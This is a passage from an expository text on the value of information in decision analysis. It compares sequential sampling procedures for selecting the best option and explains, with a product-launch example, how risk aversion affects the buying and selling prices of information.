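Sampling every option equally did worst throughout, because it gives hopeless options as many samples as close rivals. Sampling in proportion to variance did nearly as well as the leading methods only where the best option was also the noisiest. In the last column every mistake has the same opportunity cost, so the opportunity-cost version of OCBA has no advantage.

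Branke and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, of nineteen procedures, in the mid-2000s. Eighteen of these paired one of six ways of allocating samples with one of three stopping rules. The nineteenth, KN++, samples all surviving options equally and drops those that have fallen too far behind. The test problems included options with evenly spaced means, one best option with the rest tied for second, and problems drawn at random, which they thought were closer to what people meet in practice. They ran each procedure 100,000 times for most settings.

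With two equally noisy options, it is optimal to sample both equally often. With ten options, equal allocation was the least efficient, and the advantage of the Bayesian procedures grew with the number of options. In random problems with five options, the average number of samples needed to bring the expected loss down to 0.01 fell as follows:

| Procedure | Average number of samples |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers, fixed budget | 291 |
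| OCBA for opportunity cost, fixed budget | 164 |
| The same, stopping when the bound on EOC is low enough | 94 |
| The same, with a prior that matches how the problems arose | 79 |

Better placement saved 127 samples, and stopping at the right time saved another 70. Using the prior helped least, even though the prior was exactly right.

KN++ was the only one of the nineteen with a proven guarantee of correct selection, and that guarantee holds only in the limit. It could also be inefficient. In random problems with 50 options, Branke and colleagues asked for at most a 1% chance of choosing an option more than 0.1 worse than the best. KN++ took 5,845 samples on average, compared with 803 for OCBA with a matching stopping rule. KN++ was far more accurate than the target required, and the extra accuracy took more samples. When several options were close to the best, however, it could be slightly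 more efficient than the Bayesian procedures.

For payoffs in money, Branke and colleagues recommended the opportunity-cost versions of Chick and Inoue's procedure and of OCBA, with a stopping rule based on EOC. They advised against equal allocation and against Chick and Inoue's correct-selection version, which wasted samples on nearly tied options. They also recommended at least six initial samples of each option. With fewer, the first results may be close together by chance, leading the chooser to underestimate the noise and stop too soon.

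The comparison is almost twenty years old and did not include the exact one-step rule. The same researchers took up that rule next, and Chick, Branke and Schmidt (2007) derived one-step allocations that avoid most of the approximations in the 2001 procedures. The new allocations did better when the budget was small and fixed and there were few options. The 2001 procedures did better with many options, with adaptive stopping rules, or when the chooser required a high probability of correct selection. *Sequential sampling to myopically maximize the expected value of information* (2010), a later article by the same researchers, reports that with more than a few dozen samples to allocate, the harm from looking only one step ahead typically outweighed the benefit of greater accuracy.

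The likely cause is the increasing returns described in the previous section, which make a one-step calculation undervalue an option that needs several samples. In *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization*, Tolpin and colleagues (2009) also find that one-step estimates often fall far below the true value of information when the task is to select one item from a set, and they propose looking further ahead.

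Looking only one step ahead does not necessarily hurt performance in very long runs. Li and colleagues (2022), in *Asymptotic Optimality of Myopic Ranking and Selection Procedures*, give a theoretical defence of procedures that repeatedly make the best immediate improvement to an approximate objective. Their result concerns the limit of many samples, so these procedures could still perform poorly with a few hundred.

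### Measuring one attribute at a time

In all these tests, a sample gives a noisy reading of an option's whole payoff, but often a test measures only part of it. For example, a laboratory test may measure either an alloy's strength or how far it stretches before breaking, while the buyer cares about both. Herrmann and Mehta study this case, in which the chooser must decide which attribute to measure as well as which option to sample.

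Their one-step procedure repeats a preposterior analysis before each sample. For every attribute of every option, the chooser finds the highest expected utility among the options after each possible reading, then averages over the readings. The chooser measures the attribute with the highest average, which also has the highest one-step EVSI in units of utility, and starts again with the updated beliefs. A second version aims at correct selection and replaces the highest expected utility with the highest probability of being the best option.

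Herrmann and Mehta compared one-step sampling with uniform sampling, which measures every attribute of every option equally often, and with hybrids that begin uniformly and then switch. They used two sets of 20 randomly generated problems, one with 12 options and 3 attributes each, the other with 9 options and 4 attributes each, so every problem had 36 quantities to measure. Each quantity was a whole number from 1 to 15, all equally likely under the prior, and a reading could be wrong by up to 3 in either direction. The problems were designed so that an option with high scores on most attributes tended to have a low score on another.

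Each run had 180 samples, or five per quantity under uniform sampling. The hybrids allocated the first 36, 72, 108 or 144 uniformly. Herrmann and Mehta ran every procedure ten times on each problem, which gave 200 runs per set. They repeated this with two scores between 0 and 1, a weighted average of the attributes and their root mean square, which favors options with an outstanding attribute. They also repeated it for a risk-neutral chooser and for risk-averse choosers, whose degree of risk aversion varied randomly between problems.

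For the risk-neutral chooser and the version that aims at expected utility, the average opportunity costs after 180 samples, in thousandths of a point, were:

| Samples placed uniformly first | 0 | 36 | 72 | 108 | 144 | 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 options, weighted average | 7.2 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 7.3 |
| 12 options, root mean square | 9.2 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| 9 options, weighted average | 5.2 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
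| 9 options, root mean square | 11.4 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 3.6 |

The column headed 0 is pure one-step sampling, and the column headed 180 is pure uniform sampling. A hybrid has the lowest figure in every row. In the last row, pure one-step sampling had about three times the opportunity cost of uniform sampling, and the correct-selection version did worse still, at 18.0.

In the 12-option problems, the hybrids that began with 72 or 108 uniform samples had a significantly lower opportunity cost than uniform sampling for every scoring method, attitude to risk and version of the procedure. They also picked the truly best option more often. The expected-utility version that began with 108 uniform samples did so in 171 to 180 of the 200 runs, compared with 142 to 145 for uniform sampling.

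The results for the 9-option problems were less clear. The hybrids were significantly better in 12 of 16 comparisons for the risk-neutral chooser, but in only 3 of 16 for the risk-averse ones. This is weak evidence that hybrids suit risk-averse choosers less well. The hybrids' average opportunity cost was still lower than uniform sampling's in 14 of the 16 risk-averse comparisons, but most of the differences were too small to establish with 200 runs. The risk-averse averages are also harder to interpret because each combines problems with different utility functions.

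Herrmann and Mehta say that pure one-step sampling did poorly because it failed to explore. Depending on the setting, it measured only 20.7 to 28.8 of the 36 quantities on average. It often made rapid progress at first, then measured the same attribute of the same option repeatedly without changing its choice of option. A hybrid measures everything at least once before it switches, so it has some information about every option.

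They do not say why the one-step rule gets stuck, but the arithmetic of their problems suggests a likely reason, which is that a single measurement sometimes cannot change which option leads, even when several together could. Take a score that is the weighted average of three attributes, with weights of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. An unmeasured attribute has an expected value of 8 out of 15. Even if the most important attribute turned out to be 15, the option's score would rise by only 1/2 × 7/15, or about 0.23. If an unmeasured option trails the leader by 0.25, each of its attributes therefore has a one-step EVSI of exactly zero, although measuring all three could raise its score by up to 0.47.

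This cannot happen with normal beliefs, because every one-step value is then at least slightly positive. The guarantee of eventually finding the best option therefore does not carry over from the normal case. Once every available measurement has a one-step value of zero, they all tie, and a program that breaks ties in a fixed order will choose the same attribute each time. This matches the repetition Herrmann and Mehta observed.

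After the uniform phase, one-step sampling concentrated on the promising options but still sampled the others. When the hybrid switched to one-step sampling after 36 samples in the 12-option problems, the three best options received 18%, 15% and 11% of all samples and the three worst received 7%, 6% and 6%, compared with an equal share of about 8%. One-step sampling also favoured important attributes. An attribute with half the total weight received 37% of the samples, compared with 26% when all attributes counted equally.

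Starting with uniform sampling also saves computing time. In the 9-option problems, the expected-utility version took roughly 750 to 850 seconds to allocate all 180 samples one step at a time, but about 10 seconds when the first 108 were allocated uniformly. The early steps are slow because the program has to consider nearly every combination of attribute values, many of which the readings have ruled out by the later steps.

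Herrmann and Mehta therefore recommend allocating most of the samples uniformly and the rest one step at a time. No single point for switching between the two was best in every setting, and they call for tests on more kinds of problem. Their priors treated all options alike, which favours a uniform start. Someone who already has good reason to think some options are poor may do better to leave them out of the first round, since measuring each of their attributes even once would use up samples that could help distinguish between the stronger options.

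## Certainty equivalents and the price a risk-averse chooser would pay

A risk-neutral chooser would pay up to 20 for a sample with an EVSI of 20, because the EVSI is already a sum of money. A risk-averse chooser maximises expected utility, so the gain from a sample is measured in utility and must be converted into a price. Decision analysts do this in several ways, which give the same price for some utility functions and different prices for others.

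### Four measures of the gain

Let w be the chooser's assets before the decision and U the utility function. The highest expected utility that the chooser can reach without a sample is

N(w) = max_d E[ U(w + f(d, θ)) ],

and the highest with a free sample is

I(w) = E_y[ max_d E( U(w + f(d, θ)) | y ) ].

In this notation, the four measures that Abbas and Hazen define in *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* are:

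1. The expected utility increase is I(w) − N(w).
2. The certainty equivalent increase is U⁻¹(I(w)) − U⁻¹(N(w)).
3. The buying price is the amount b for which I(w − b) = N(w).
4. The selling price is the amount s for which N(w + s) = I(w).

A chooser who pays the buying price is as well off as they would be without the sample. The selling price applies to someone who already has a right to the sample. For example, a competitor might offer a firm cash for a market test slot that the firm has already booked and paid for. The selling price is the amount at which the firm would be equally happy to keep the slot or take the cash.

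The first two measures compare deciding with and without the sample at the same level of assets. The two prices involve a change in assets, and the chooser picks the best option again at the new level. A payment can therefore change how much the chooser dislikes a given risk, and even which option they prefer.

### The launch at a risk tolerance of 200

Suppose the firm in the launch example has the utility function

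u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/200),

where x is its profit in thousands of dollars. This is an exponential utility function, and the 200 is the firm's risk tolerance, usually written ρ. A higher risk tolerance means less risk aversion. As a rule of thumb, a chooser with risk tolerance ρ is almost indifferent to an even chance of winning ρ or losing half of ρ, and the launch happens to be just such a gamble.

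A profit of 200 has a utility of 0.632, a loss of 100 has −0.649, and staying out has 0. Launching without a test has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.632 − 0.5 × 0.649, or about −0.0083, which corresponds to a certainty equivalent of −1.7. The firm therefore stays out, although the launch has an expected profit of 50.

With the market test that is right 80% of the time, the figures are:

| Report | Expected utility of launching | Certainty equivalent of launching | Best choice | Certainty equivalent of best choice |
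|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.376 | 94.3 | Launch | 94.3 |
| Unfavourable | −0.393 | −66.2 | Do not launch | 0 |

Each report has probability 0.5, so the expected utility of deciding after the test is 0.5 × 0.376 = 0.188. The certainty equivalent is −200 × ln(1 − 0.188), or about 41.6 thousand dollars. Without the test it is 0, so the test is worth about $41,600. That is about twice the $20,000 it is worth to a risk-neutral firm, although in other decisions risk aversion lowers the value of a sample.

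Before the test, the firm doesn't know which report it will get, so it faces an even chance of a position worth 94.3 and one worth 0. The certainty equivalent of that chance is 41.6, the same as before. Averaging the certainty equivalents in the last column gives 47.2, which is too high because it treats the firm as risk-averse about demand but risk-neutral about the report. The difference of 5.5 is the discount for the risk in the report.

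The calculation can thus be split into two steps, as long as both use the utility function. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives this as one reason for using expected utility to model an analyst who decides whether to do costly research. Valuing the analyst's pay first for each possible finding and then across the findings gives the same result as valuing the final payment directly.

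The error could lead to a bad purchase. If the test cost 45, a firm that had averaged would buy it and have a certainty equivalent of −3.4, instead of the 0 it could have had by doing nothing.

### Opportunity cost in money and in utility

With an even prior, the expected opportunity cost in money is 50 for launching and 100 for staying out. A firm that minimized this cost would launch without testing, but this firm prefers not to. The figures are correct, but they count a dollar of missed profit the same as a dollar of loss, whereas a risk-averse firm gives the loss more weight.

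The remedy is to convert each payoff to utility before subtracting. The opportunity costs are then:

| | Good demand | Bad demand | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0 | 0.649 | 0.324 |
| Do not launch | 0.632 | 0 | 0.316 |

Staying out now has the lower expected opportunity cost. The difference of 0.0083 equals the difference in expected utility between the two options, because the earlier derivation holds for any payoff scale, including utility. Herrmann and Mehta likewise define the best option in their sampling problem as the one with the highest true utility.

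The order of the two operations matters. If the firm subtracted the payoffs first and then applied u to the money shortfalls, it would compare an even chance of a 100 shortfall with an even chance of a 200 shortfall, and launching would again come out ahead. This is the same mistake as using squared opportunity costs to express risk aversion.

The three identities that link opportunity cost to the value of information also hold for utility. The best choice without the test has an expected opportunity cost of 0.316 in utility, and deciding after the test lowers it to 0.128. The difference of 0.188 is the increase in expected utility. In money, the same change of plan lowers the expected opportunity cost from 100 to 30, so expected profit rises by 70. But the firm would pay only 41.6 for the test, because the new plan still has a one-in-ten chance of losing 100.

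Ranking samples by expected opportunity cost in money can also lead a risk-averse firm to choose the wrong one. The earlier alternative to the 0.8 test errs only by giving favourable reports when demand is bad, and a risk-neutral firm prefers it. But it leads to a failed launch one time in four, compared with one in ten for the 0.8 test. It leaves an expected opportunity cost in utility of 0.162, compared with 0.128 for the 0.8 test, and the risk-averse firm would pay 33.4 for it and 41.6 for the 0.8 test.

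### Why the difference is a price under exponential utility

The market test's value of 41.6 is a certainty equivalent increase. It is also the most that the firm should pay, and the proof rests on what a sure payment does to a certainty equivalent. Let W be an uncertain amount of money and c a sure payment. Under exponential utility,

CE(W − c) = −ρ ln E[exp(−(W − c)/ρ)]
= −ρ ln( exp(c/ρ) × E[exp(−W/ρ)] )
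= CE(W) − c.

The payment c factors out of the expectation as a constant, and the logarithm turns this factor back into c. Paying c therefore lowers the certainty equivalent of any prospect by exactly c, however risky it is. The same is true for linear utility, because the certainty equivalent is then the mean.

Now suppose the chooser pays b for a sample. After each possible result, the certainty equivalent of every option falls by b, so the ranking of the options does not change and the chooser picks the same ones as with a free sample. The certainty equivalent of the whole plan also falls by b. At the buying price it must equal the certainty equivalent of deciding without the sample:

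(CE with a free sample) − b = CE without the sample.

So b is the certainty equivalent increase. The selling price s also equals this increase, because receiving s raises the certainty equivalent of deciding without the sample by s. None of these amounts depends on the chooser's assets, so the launch example did not need to specify the assets.

For a risk-neutral chooser, all of this reduces to EVSI. Ponssard (1974), in *A Note on Information Value Theory for Experiments Defined in Extensive Form*, therefore makes linear utility for money a condition for interpreting the expected value of information as the highest price worth paying.

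Abbas and Hazen prove the converse as well: if a sure payment always shifts the certainty equivalent by its own amount, utility must be linear or exponential. The key step is that the payment must leave the chooser's ranking of gambles unchanged, which requires U(x − c) to be a rescaled version of U(x). Differentiating gives

U′(x − c) = a(c) × U′(x),

where a(c) depends on the payment but not on x. Moving down by c must therefore multiply the slope of the utility function by the same factor everywhere. Only a constant slope or an exponential one has this property for every c.

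Liu and Saona rely on this in their study of an analyst whose pay depends on how well a forecast matches the outcome. The investor who sets the pay does not know how much the research will cost the analyst, and so wants a payment rule that raises the highest cost at which the analyst would still do the research as far as possible. With exponential utility, that highest cost is the certainty equivalent of the pay with the research minus the certainty equivalent without it, so Liu and Saona can look for the rule that maximizes this difference.

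The same property makes the certainty equivalent of a normally distributed payoff easy to calculate. It is the mean minus the variance divided by 2ρ, where ρ is the risk tolerance. Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, considers an oil company with a risk tolerance of $100 million that may drill a well. The well's net value has a mean of $10 million and a standard deviation of $20 million, so the certainty equivalent of drilling is $8 million (10 − 400/200).

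The company can first buy a seismic survey for $2 million, whose result has a correlation of 0.5 with the well's true value. Bickel derives an exact formula for the buying price, which gives about $1.26 million with these figures. A free survey would raise the certainty equivalent from $8 million to $9.26 million, but at $2 million the company should do without it. Bickel rejects the argument that the survey is worth buying because perfect information is worth $4.9 million. He also rejects the argument that a correlation of 0.5 makes the survey half as good as perfect information, since the buying price is only roughly a quarter of that value.

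### When the price depends on wealth

Suppose the firm in the launch example has assets of 300 and its utility is the logarithm of its total assets. Launching without a test leaves it with 500 or 200, which has a certainty equivalent of √(500 × 200), or 316.2. This is more than 300, so the firm launches. With a free test it ends up with 500 with probability 0.4, 200 with probability 0.1 and 300 with probability 0.5, which has a certainty equivalent of 353.4.

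The test therefore raises the certainty equivalent by 37.2. If the firm paid 37.2 for it, however, the firm would be worse off than without the test, because the payment would make it poorer, and a poorer firm with this utility function discounts the remaining risk more heavily. The buying price is 35.2. Paying this lowers the certainty equivalent by the full 37.2, which includes the payment itself and a further 1.9 from the larger discount for the risk of the tested launch.

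The selling price is lower still, at 33.9. A firm that sells the test goes back to launching without it, but the added wealth makes the firm more willing to take that gamble. The certainty equivalent of the gamble's gain rises from 16.2 to 19.5. The 33.9 in cash and this extra 3.3 together compensate the firm for losing the test.

The buying price is not always above the selling price. Repeating the calculation for other levels of assets gives:

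| Assets | Choice without the test | Certainty equivalent increase | Buying price | Selling price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Do not launch | 38.6 | 29.0 | 38.6 |
| 200 | Indifferent | 46.2 | 40.5 | 38.3 |
| 300 | Launch | 37.2 | 35.2 | 33.9 |
| 600 | Launch | 28.6 | 28.2 | 27.8 |

With assets of 150, the firm stays out if it has no test, so its alternative is a sure amount. The test's buying and selling prices are therefore those of a lottery that pays 200 with probability 0.4, loses 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise pays nothing. Lewandowski (2013), in *Risk Attitudes, Buying and Selling Price for a Lottery and Simple Strategies*, proves that when absolute risk aversion falls as wealth rises, the selling price of any lottery worth buying is higher than its buying price. Logarithmic utility meets this condition, and here the selling price is 9.6 higher. The order changes in the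 rows below because the firm's alternative becomes a gamble, which is more attractive to the firm when it has more cash.

The table also shows that a richer firm may pay more or less for the same test. The buying price rises from 29.0 to 40.5 as assets grow from 150 to 200, then falls. A firm with 150 can hardly afford a failed launch on top of the fee, while a very rich firm is close to risk-neutral for stakes of this size, so its price approaches the EVSI of 20. According to Abbas and Hazen, Irving LaValle showed in 1968 that the value of information has no general tendency to rise or fall with wealth. He also showed that the value is the same at every level of wealth only under linear or exponential utility.

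LaValle's basic results assume a chooser with ordinary probabilities. Lavalle and Xu (1990) extend them to choosers whose degrees of belief need not add up as probabilities do. The extension fails if such a chooser would gain by picking an experiment at random. In that case, only the whole set of available experiments can in general have a value, not individual experiments.

### Rankings that reverse

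Within one decision, three of the four measures always rank samples in the same order, but the fourth may not. The expected utility increase and the certainty equivalent increase both compare I(w) with a fixed starting point. The selling price s solves N(w + s) = I(w), where N does not depend on the sample. A sample with a higher I(w) therefore ranks higher on all three, and a chooser who wants the best of several samples can use any of them.

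The buying price can rank samples differently, because it solves I(w − b) = N(w) and so compares them at a lower level of assets. The two market tests provide an example. Let the firm have logarithmic utility and assets of 500:

| | 0.8 test | One-sided test |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalent increase | 30.26 | 30.36 |
| Selling price | 29.17 | 29.27 |
| Buying price | 29.67 | 29.45 |

If both tests were free, the firm would choose the one-sided test, but it would pay more for the 0.8 test. The plan based on the one-sided test has a higher expected profit, 75 compared with 70, but also a higher risk of a failed launch. With this utility function, the firm accepts that risk only when its assets are above about 490. It has 500 before paying for a test and about 470 afterwards, so a payment of that size makes it prefer the less risky plan based on the 0.8 test.

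Hazen and Sounderpandian (1999), in *Lottery Acquisition versus Information Acquisition*, identified this kind of reversal and showed that it is consistent with expected utility. A chooser may prefer source A to source B when both are free, and even take a greater risk to get A, yet pay more money for B. They relate the reversal to the gap between buying and selling prices for lotteries. They show that for any collection of lotteries, one can construct a decision with information sources that have the same buying and selling prices as the lotteries. They conclude that among choosers who maximise expected utility, only those with linear or exponential utility are immune to such reversals.

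The amounts at stake in a reversal tend to be small. In the table, the buying prices differ by 0.22, or about 220 dollars on a fee of nearly 30,000. Bakır and Klutke (2011), in *Information and preference reversals in lotteries*, give a case in which one source has the higher expected utility increase but a buying price of $2.95, compared with $2.98 for the other. The chooser in that case has a cubic utility function and is risk-seeking over the amounts involved. The two sources were also close together in the many other counterexamples they constructed. One would expect this, since the payment can change the chooser's mind only if the chooser was nearly indifferent to begin with.

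They also give a condition that rules out a reversal. If the chooser is risk-averse, but less so at higher wealth, and source A raises expected utility more than source B at every level of wealth from zero up to the present one, then A also has the higher buying price. The firm with 500 doesn't meet this condition, because its ranking of the tests changes at about 490. Bakır and Klutke show that checking two levels of wealth is enough if the utility function is one under which the ranking of any two gambles changes at most once as wealth rises, each source reveals only whether a single event has happened, and the chooser is considering a single lottery.

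Hazen (2025), in *Note*, revisits the claim that buying and selling prices rank information sources in the same order only if utility is linear or exponential. The 1999 paper did not make clear whether the claim covered the sources available in one decision or those in all decisions that share a utility function. Hazen proves the claim for all such decisions together, but it is false for a single decision. The simplest counterexample is a set of sources in which each adds detail to the last, such as one market test, that test plus a second, and both plus a third. A more detailed source has a higher buying price and a higher selling price whatever the utility function, so the two rankings agree even for a chooser with logarithmic utility.

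### Comparing sources across departments

An organisation often has to compare information for different decisions. For example, an oil company may have teams in several regions that each want to survey their own area, and headquarters has to decide which surveys to fund. Abbas and Hazen ask which measure the teams should report if they all use the company's utility function.

The expected utility increase is unsuitable even under exponential utility, as their example of two departments shows. Department 1 can stay at $0 or take an even chance of winning or losing $1,000. Department 2 can take a sure $1,000 or a gamble that pays $2,000 with probability 0.9 and loses $2,000 with probability 0.1. Each department could learn the outcome of its own gamble before choosing. With a risk tolerance of $3,000, the values of this information are:

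| | Department 1 | Department 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility increase, calculated by the department | 0.142 | 0.123 |
| Expected utility increase, calculated by headquarters | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Buying price, calculated by either | $459 | $623 |

Department 1 ranks first on the departments' own figures for utility, but department 2 ranks first on buying price. Abbas and Hazen find this conflict at every risk tolerance between about $2,200 and $4,850.

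If headquarters analyses both decisions together, department 2 also ranks first by utility. Without information, department 2 takes its gamble, which has a certainty equivalent of about $1,261. Headquarters includes this amount when it values department 1's information, so each further dollar adds less utility and department 1's utility figure falls from 0.142 to 0.093. Department 2's figure stays the same because department 1 would have $0 without information. Neither buying price changes, because under exponential utility an independent payoff elsewhere adds the same certainty equivalent with and without the information.

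Abbas and Hazen prove that this holds generally. If utility is linear or exponential, and a department's payoff is independent of the rest of the organisation's and adds to it, then the certainty equivalent increase is the same whether the department or headquarters calculates it. Headquarters can also let the department choose its own options, because the department's best choice is part of the best plan for the whole organisation. The expected utility increase is the same for both only if utility is linear. Under exponential utility, only the ratio of that increase to the optimal expected utility is the same, and ranking information sources by that ratio can still mislead headquarters.

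Across all decisions that share a utility function, the certainty equivalent increase ranks information sources in the same order as the buying price if and only if utility is linear or exponential, in which case the two are equal. It ranks them in the same order as the expected utility increase only if utility is linear.

Other utility functions undermine the delegation itself. An exercise in *Solutions to Tutorial #7* (2024), from a university course on decision analysis, gives a chooser logarithmic utility and $20. A deal with an even chance of winning $15 or losing $9 has a certainty equivalent of −$0.38, and one with an even chance of winning $25 or losing $10 has a certainty equivalent of $1.21. Together they have a certainty equivalent of −$4.76, because losing on both would leave the chooser with only $1. Two departments of an organisation with this utility function therefore could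 not separately value their projects or the information about them.

Abbas told Gruet (2026), in *Your Company Could be Buying the Wrong Information*, that most people use the expected utility increase, partly because it is simpler to calculate, and that organisations lose significant sums as a result. The theorems establish that the rankings can conflict, but the article gives no evidence of how often organisations make this mistake or how much money they lose by it. An organisation that maximises expected money, as health economists usually assume a public payer does, cannot make this mistake. An organisation with exponential utility can correct it with one extra step, converting the two expected utilities to certainty equivalents before subtracting.

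### How far off the difference can be

Herrmann and Mehta advise a risk-averse chooser to price information by taking the difference in certainty equivalents. This difference is the exact price in every decision only if utility is linear or exponential. For other utility functions it is an approximation, and the direction of its error is often known.

Most economists think it realistic that people become more willing to take a given gamble as they grow richer. By Lewandowski's results, this is equivalent to the certainty equivalent of any gamble's gain rising with wealth. Taking c away from someone in a risky position then lowers their certainty equivalent by more than c. If they paid the full difference between their certainty equivalents with and without a free sample, their certainty equivalent would fall by at least that difference, leaving them no better off than without the sample and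 usually worse off. So the buying price cannot exceed the difference. Neither can the selling price, because cash raises the certainty equivalent of deciding without the sample by at least its own amount.

For these choosers, the difference in certainty equivalents is an upper limit on both prices, so they can safely reject a sample that costs more than the difference. It overstates the buying price more when the stakes are larger relative to their assets. In the logarithmic example, it is about 1% too high for a firm with assets of 600, 5% for one with 300, and 33% for one with 150.

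*Solutions to Tutorial #7* has a case at the other extreme, in which a risk-seeking chooser with $1,000 faces payoffs between $100 and $375 and has a utility proportional to the square of total assets. The solutions state that the difference in certainty equivalents is not a valid price here. That is correct, but the error would be only four cents, since the difference is $44.62 and the buying price is $44.66. The error is also in the other direction, because a payment makes this chooser more inclined to take risks.

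Someone who has been quoted a price can decide whether to buy the information without solving for the buying price. *Solutions to Tutorial #7* subtracts the quoted price of $15 from every outcome of the informed plan, recalculates the best choices and finds an expected utility of 164.8. The expected utility without the information is 157.3, so the chooser should buy. This comparison is valid for any utility function and takes no more work than calculating the value of free information.

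## Whether risk aversion makes a sample worth more or less

A firm with a risk tolerance of 200 would pay about 41.6 for the market test, twice as much as a risk-neutral firm. A still more cautious firm, with a risk tolerance of 50, would pay nothing for it. With exponential utility and amounts in thousands of dollars, the highest prices worth paying are:

| Risk tolerance | Choice without information | Market test | Perfect information |
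|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (risk-neutral) | Launch | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| 1,000 | Launch | 25.2 | 56.2 |
| 500 | Launch | 30.3 | 62.2 |
| 208 | Indifferent | 42.6 | 76.8 |
| 200 | Do not launch | 41.6 | 76.0 |
| 100 | Do not launch | 19.1 | 56.6 |
| 50 | Do not launch | 0 | 33.7 |

Both prices rise with risk aversion until the firm is indifferent about launching without the test, and then fall. If the firm would launch without the test, testing cuts its probability of losing 100 from 0.5 to 0.1, and the more it dislikes that loss, the more it will pay. A firm that would not launch without the test has no loss to avoid. For it, testing is a gamble with a 0.4 chance of gaining 200 and a 0.1 chance of losing 100, and it pays the fee whatever happens. Greater risk aversion makes this gamble less attractive, so the firm will pay less for the test.

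A very risk-averse firm may make the same choice whatever the test result. A risk-neutral firm launches when the probability of good demand is above 1/3. The threshold rises to 0.51 for a firm with a risk tolerance of 200 and to 0.87 for one with a risk tolerance of 50. A favourable report raises the probability only to 0.8, so the firm with a tolerance of 50, the most cautious in the table, stays out even then. The test is worthless at any risk tolerance below about 63. Perfect information still has some value because it can raise the probability to 1.

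*The Determinants of Information Value* (Hilton, 1981) found that characteristics of the chooser and of the decision do not consistently raise or lower the value of information. Yet *A Normalized Value for Information Purchases* (Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano, 2017) quotes a remark from 2000 that economists and businessmen widely believe risk aversion raises it.

Whitmeyer (2022), in *Making Information More Valuable*, finds that, except in special cases, no change in risk aversion makes every source of information more valuable, in utility, under every prior. The launch example shows why. Suppose the prior probability of good demand is 0.4 and a weak test will move it to 0.3 or 0.5. The test has value to the risk-neutral firm, whose threshold of 1/3 lies between those figures. It has none to the firm with a risk tolerance of 200, whose threshold is 0.51, because that firm would stay out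 after either result. If the prior is 0.5 instead and a weak test will move it to 0.45 or 0.55, the test has value only to the cautious firm, because the risk-neutral firm would launch after either result.

### Choosers who would otherwise play safe

The effect of risk aversion is easier to determine when we know what the chooser would do without information. Abbas, Bakır and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of Risk Aversion on the Value of Information*, study a chooser who can accept or reject an uncertain investment. If two choosers would both reject it without information, the more risk-averse one values information less. This holds for perfect information and for partial information that narrows the outcome to a group of possibilities. Mehrez (1985), in *The Effect of Risk Aversion on the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, had similarly shown that, for a class of projects with no expected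 profit, a risk-neutral chooser would pay at least as much for perfect information as a risk-averse one.

By buying information, someone who would otherwise play safe swaps a sure amount for a gamble. If a cautious chooser prefers that gamble to the sure amount, a less cautious one does too. The less cautious chooser would be better off than without the information even if they only copied the cautious one's decision after every result. They would therefore pay any price the cautious chooser would. Kihlstrom (2022), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Information for Investors*, similarly describes acquiring information as a risky investment for an investor who bears no risk when uninformed.

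If a failed launch would lose 500 instead of 100, even a risk-neutral firm would not launch without a test. The more risk-averse the firm, the less the market test is then worth: 30 to the risk-neutral firm, 7.7 to one with a risk tolerance of 1,000, and nothing to one with a risk tolerance of 200.

A seller of information rarely knows the buyers' utility functions, so an upper limit on what they will pay is useful. Lawrence, in *Attitude towards risk, prospect variability, and the value of imperfect information*, gives a condition under which no risk-averse buyer values a source above its risk-neutral value. The condition holds if a risk-neutral chooser's expected payoffs after each possible result, minus that value, are more spread out than the payoff the same chooser would face without the information. Checking this takes only risk-neutral calculations. The condition always holds when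 the risk-neutral choice without the information is a sure amount. It fails in the original launch example, where launching untested is riskier than waiting for the report.

### Markets with bets of any size

Cabrales and colleagues study investors who can place any bet that has no expected profit under the prior. The investors are risk-averse, so they do not bet without information, and all of them start from a safe position. Cabrales and colleagues prove that one investor buys information whenever another does, whatever the wealth of either, if and only if the first investor's risk aversion at every level of wealth is no higher than the second's at any level. Many pairs of investors cannot be ranked this way.

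For exponential utility with risk tolerance ρ, their results give the highest price as

−ρ ln Σ_s P(s) exp(−D_s), where D_s = Σ_k p_k ln(p_k / q_k).

Here P(s) is the probability of result s, p_k is the prior probability of state k and q_k is its posterior probability after that result. D_s, the relative entropy, measures how far the result moves the investor's beliefs. For a report that is right 80% of the time about two equally likely states, D_s is 0.223 after either result, so the price is 0.223ρ. An investor with a risk tolerance of 50 would pay 11.2 for it. The firm with the same risk tolerance would pay nothing for the market test, because it has to launch fully or not at all, while the investor can place a small bet.

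They also put rough dollar figures on the formula, using published estimates of wealth and risk aversion that imply risk tolerances from about $2,000 to $550,000. Everyone in that range would buy the 80% report at up to about $446, and nobody in it would pay more than about $123,000. These figures are illustrative and depend heavily on the assumption that bets are unlimited. In the same model, perfect information is worth any price, because an investor who knows that a state is impossible can bet against it without limit.

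Cabrales and colleagues give a counterexample in which the investment is attractive from the start. An asset costs $1 and pays $10 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. The investor can pay $0.50 to learn the outcome before deciding whether to buy. With a risk tolerance above about $4.30, the investor buys the asset without the information. Between about $0.22 and $4.30, the investor pays for the information. Below that, the investor does nothing, because even a 10% chance of wasting the fee is too much.

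### Choosers who would otherwise take the gamble

Abbas and colleagues find that if two decision makers would both accept the investment without information, the more risk-averse one values perfect information more. In the launch example, a firm that pays b for perfect information ends up with either 200 − b or −b, instead of 200 or −100. Like a buyer of insurance, the firm gives up part of the gain to make the loss smaller, and that trade appeals more to risk-averse people.

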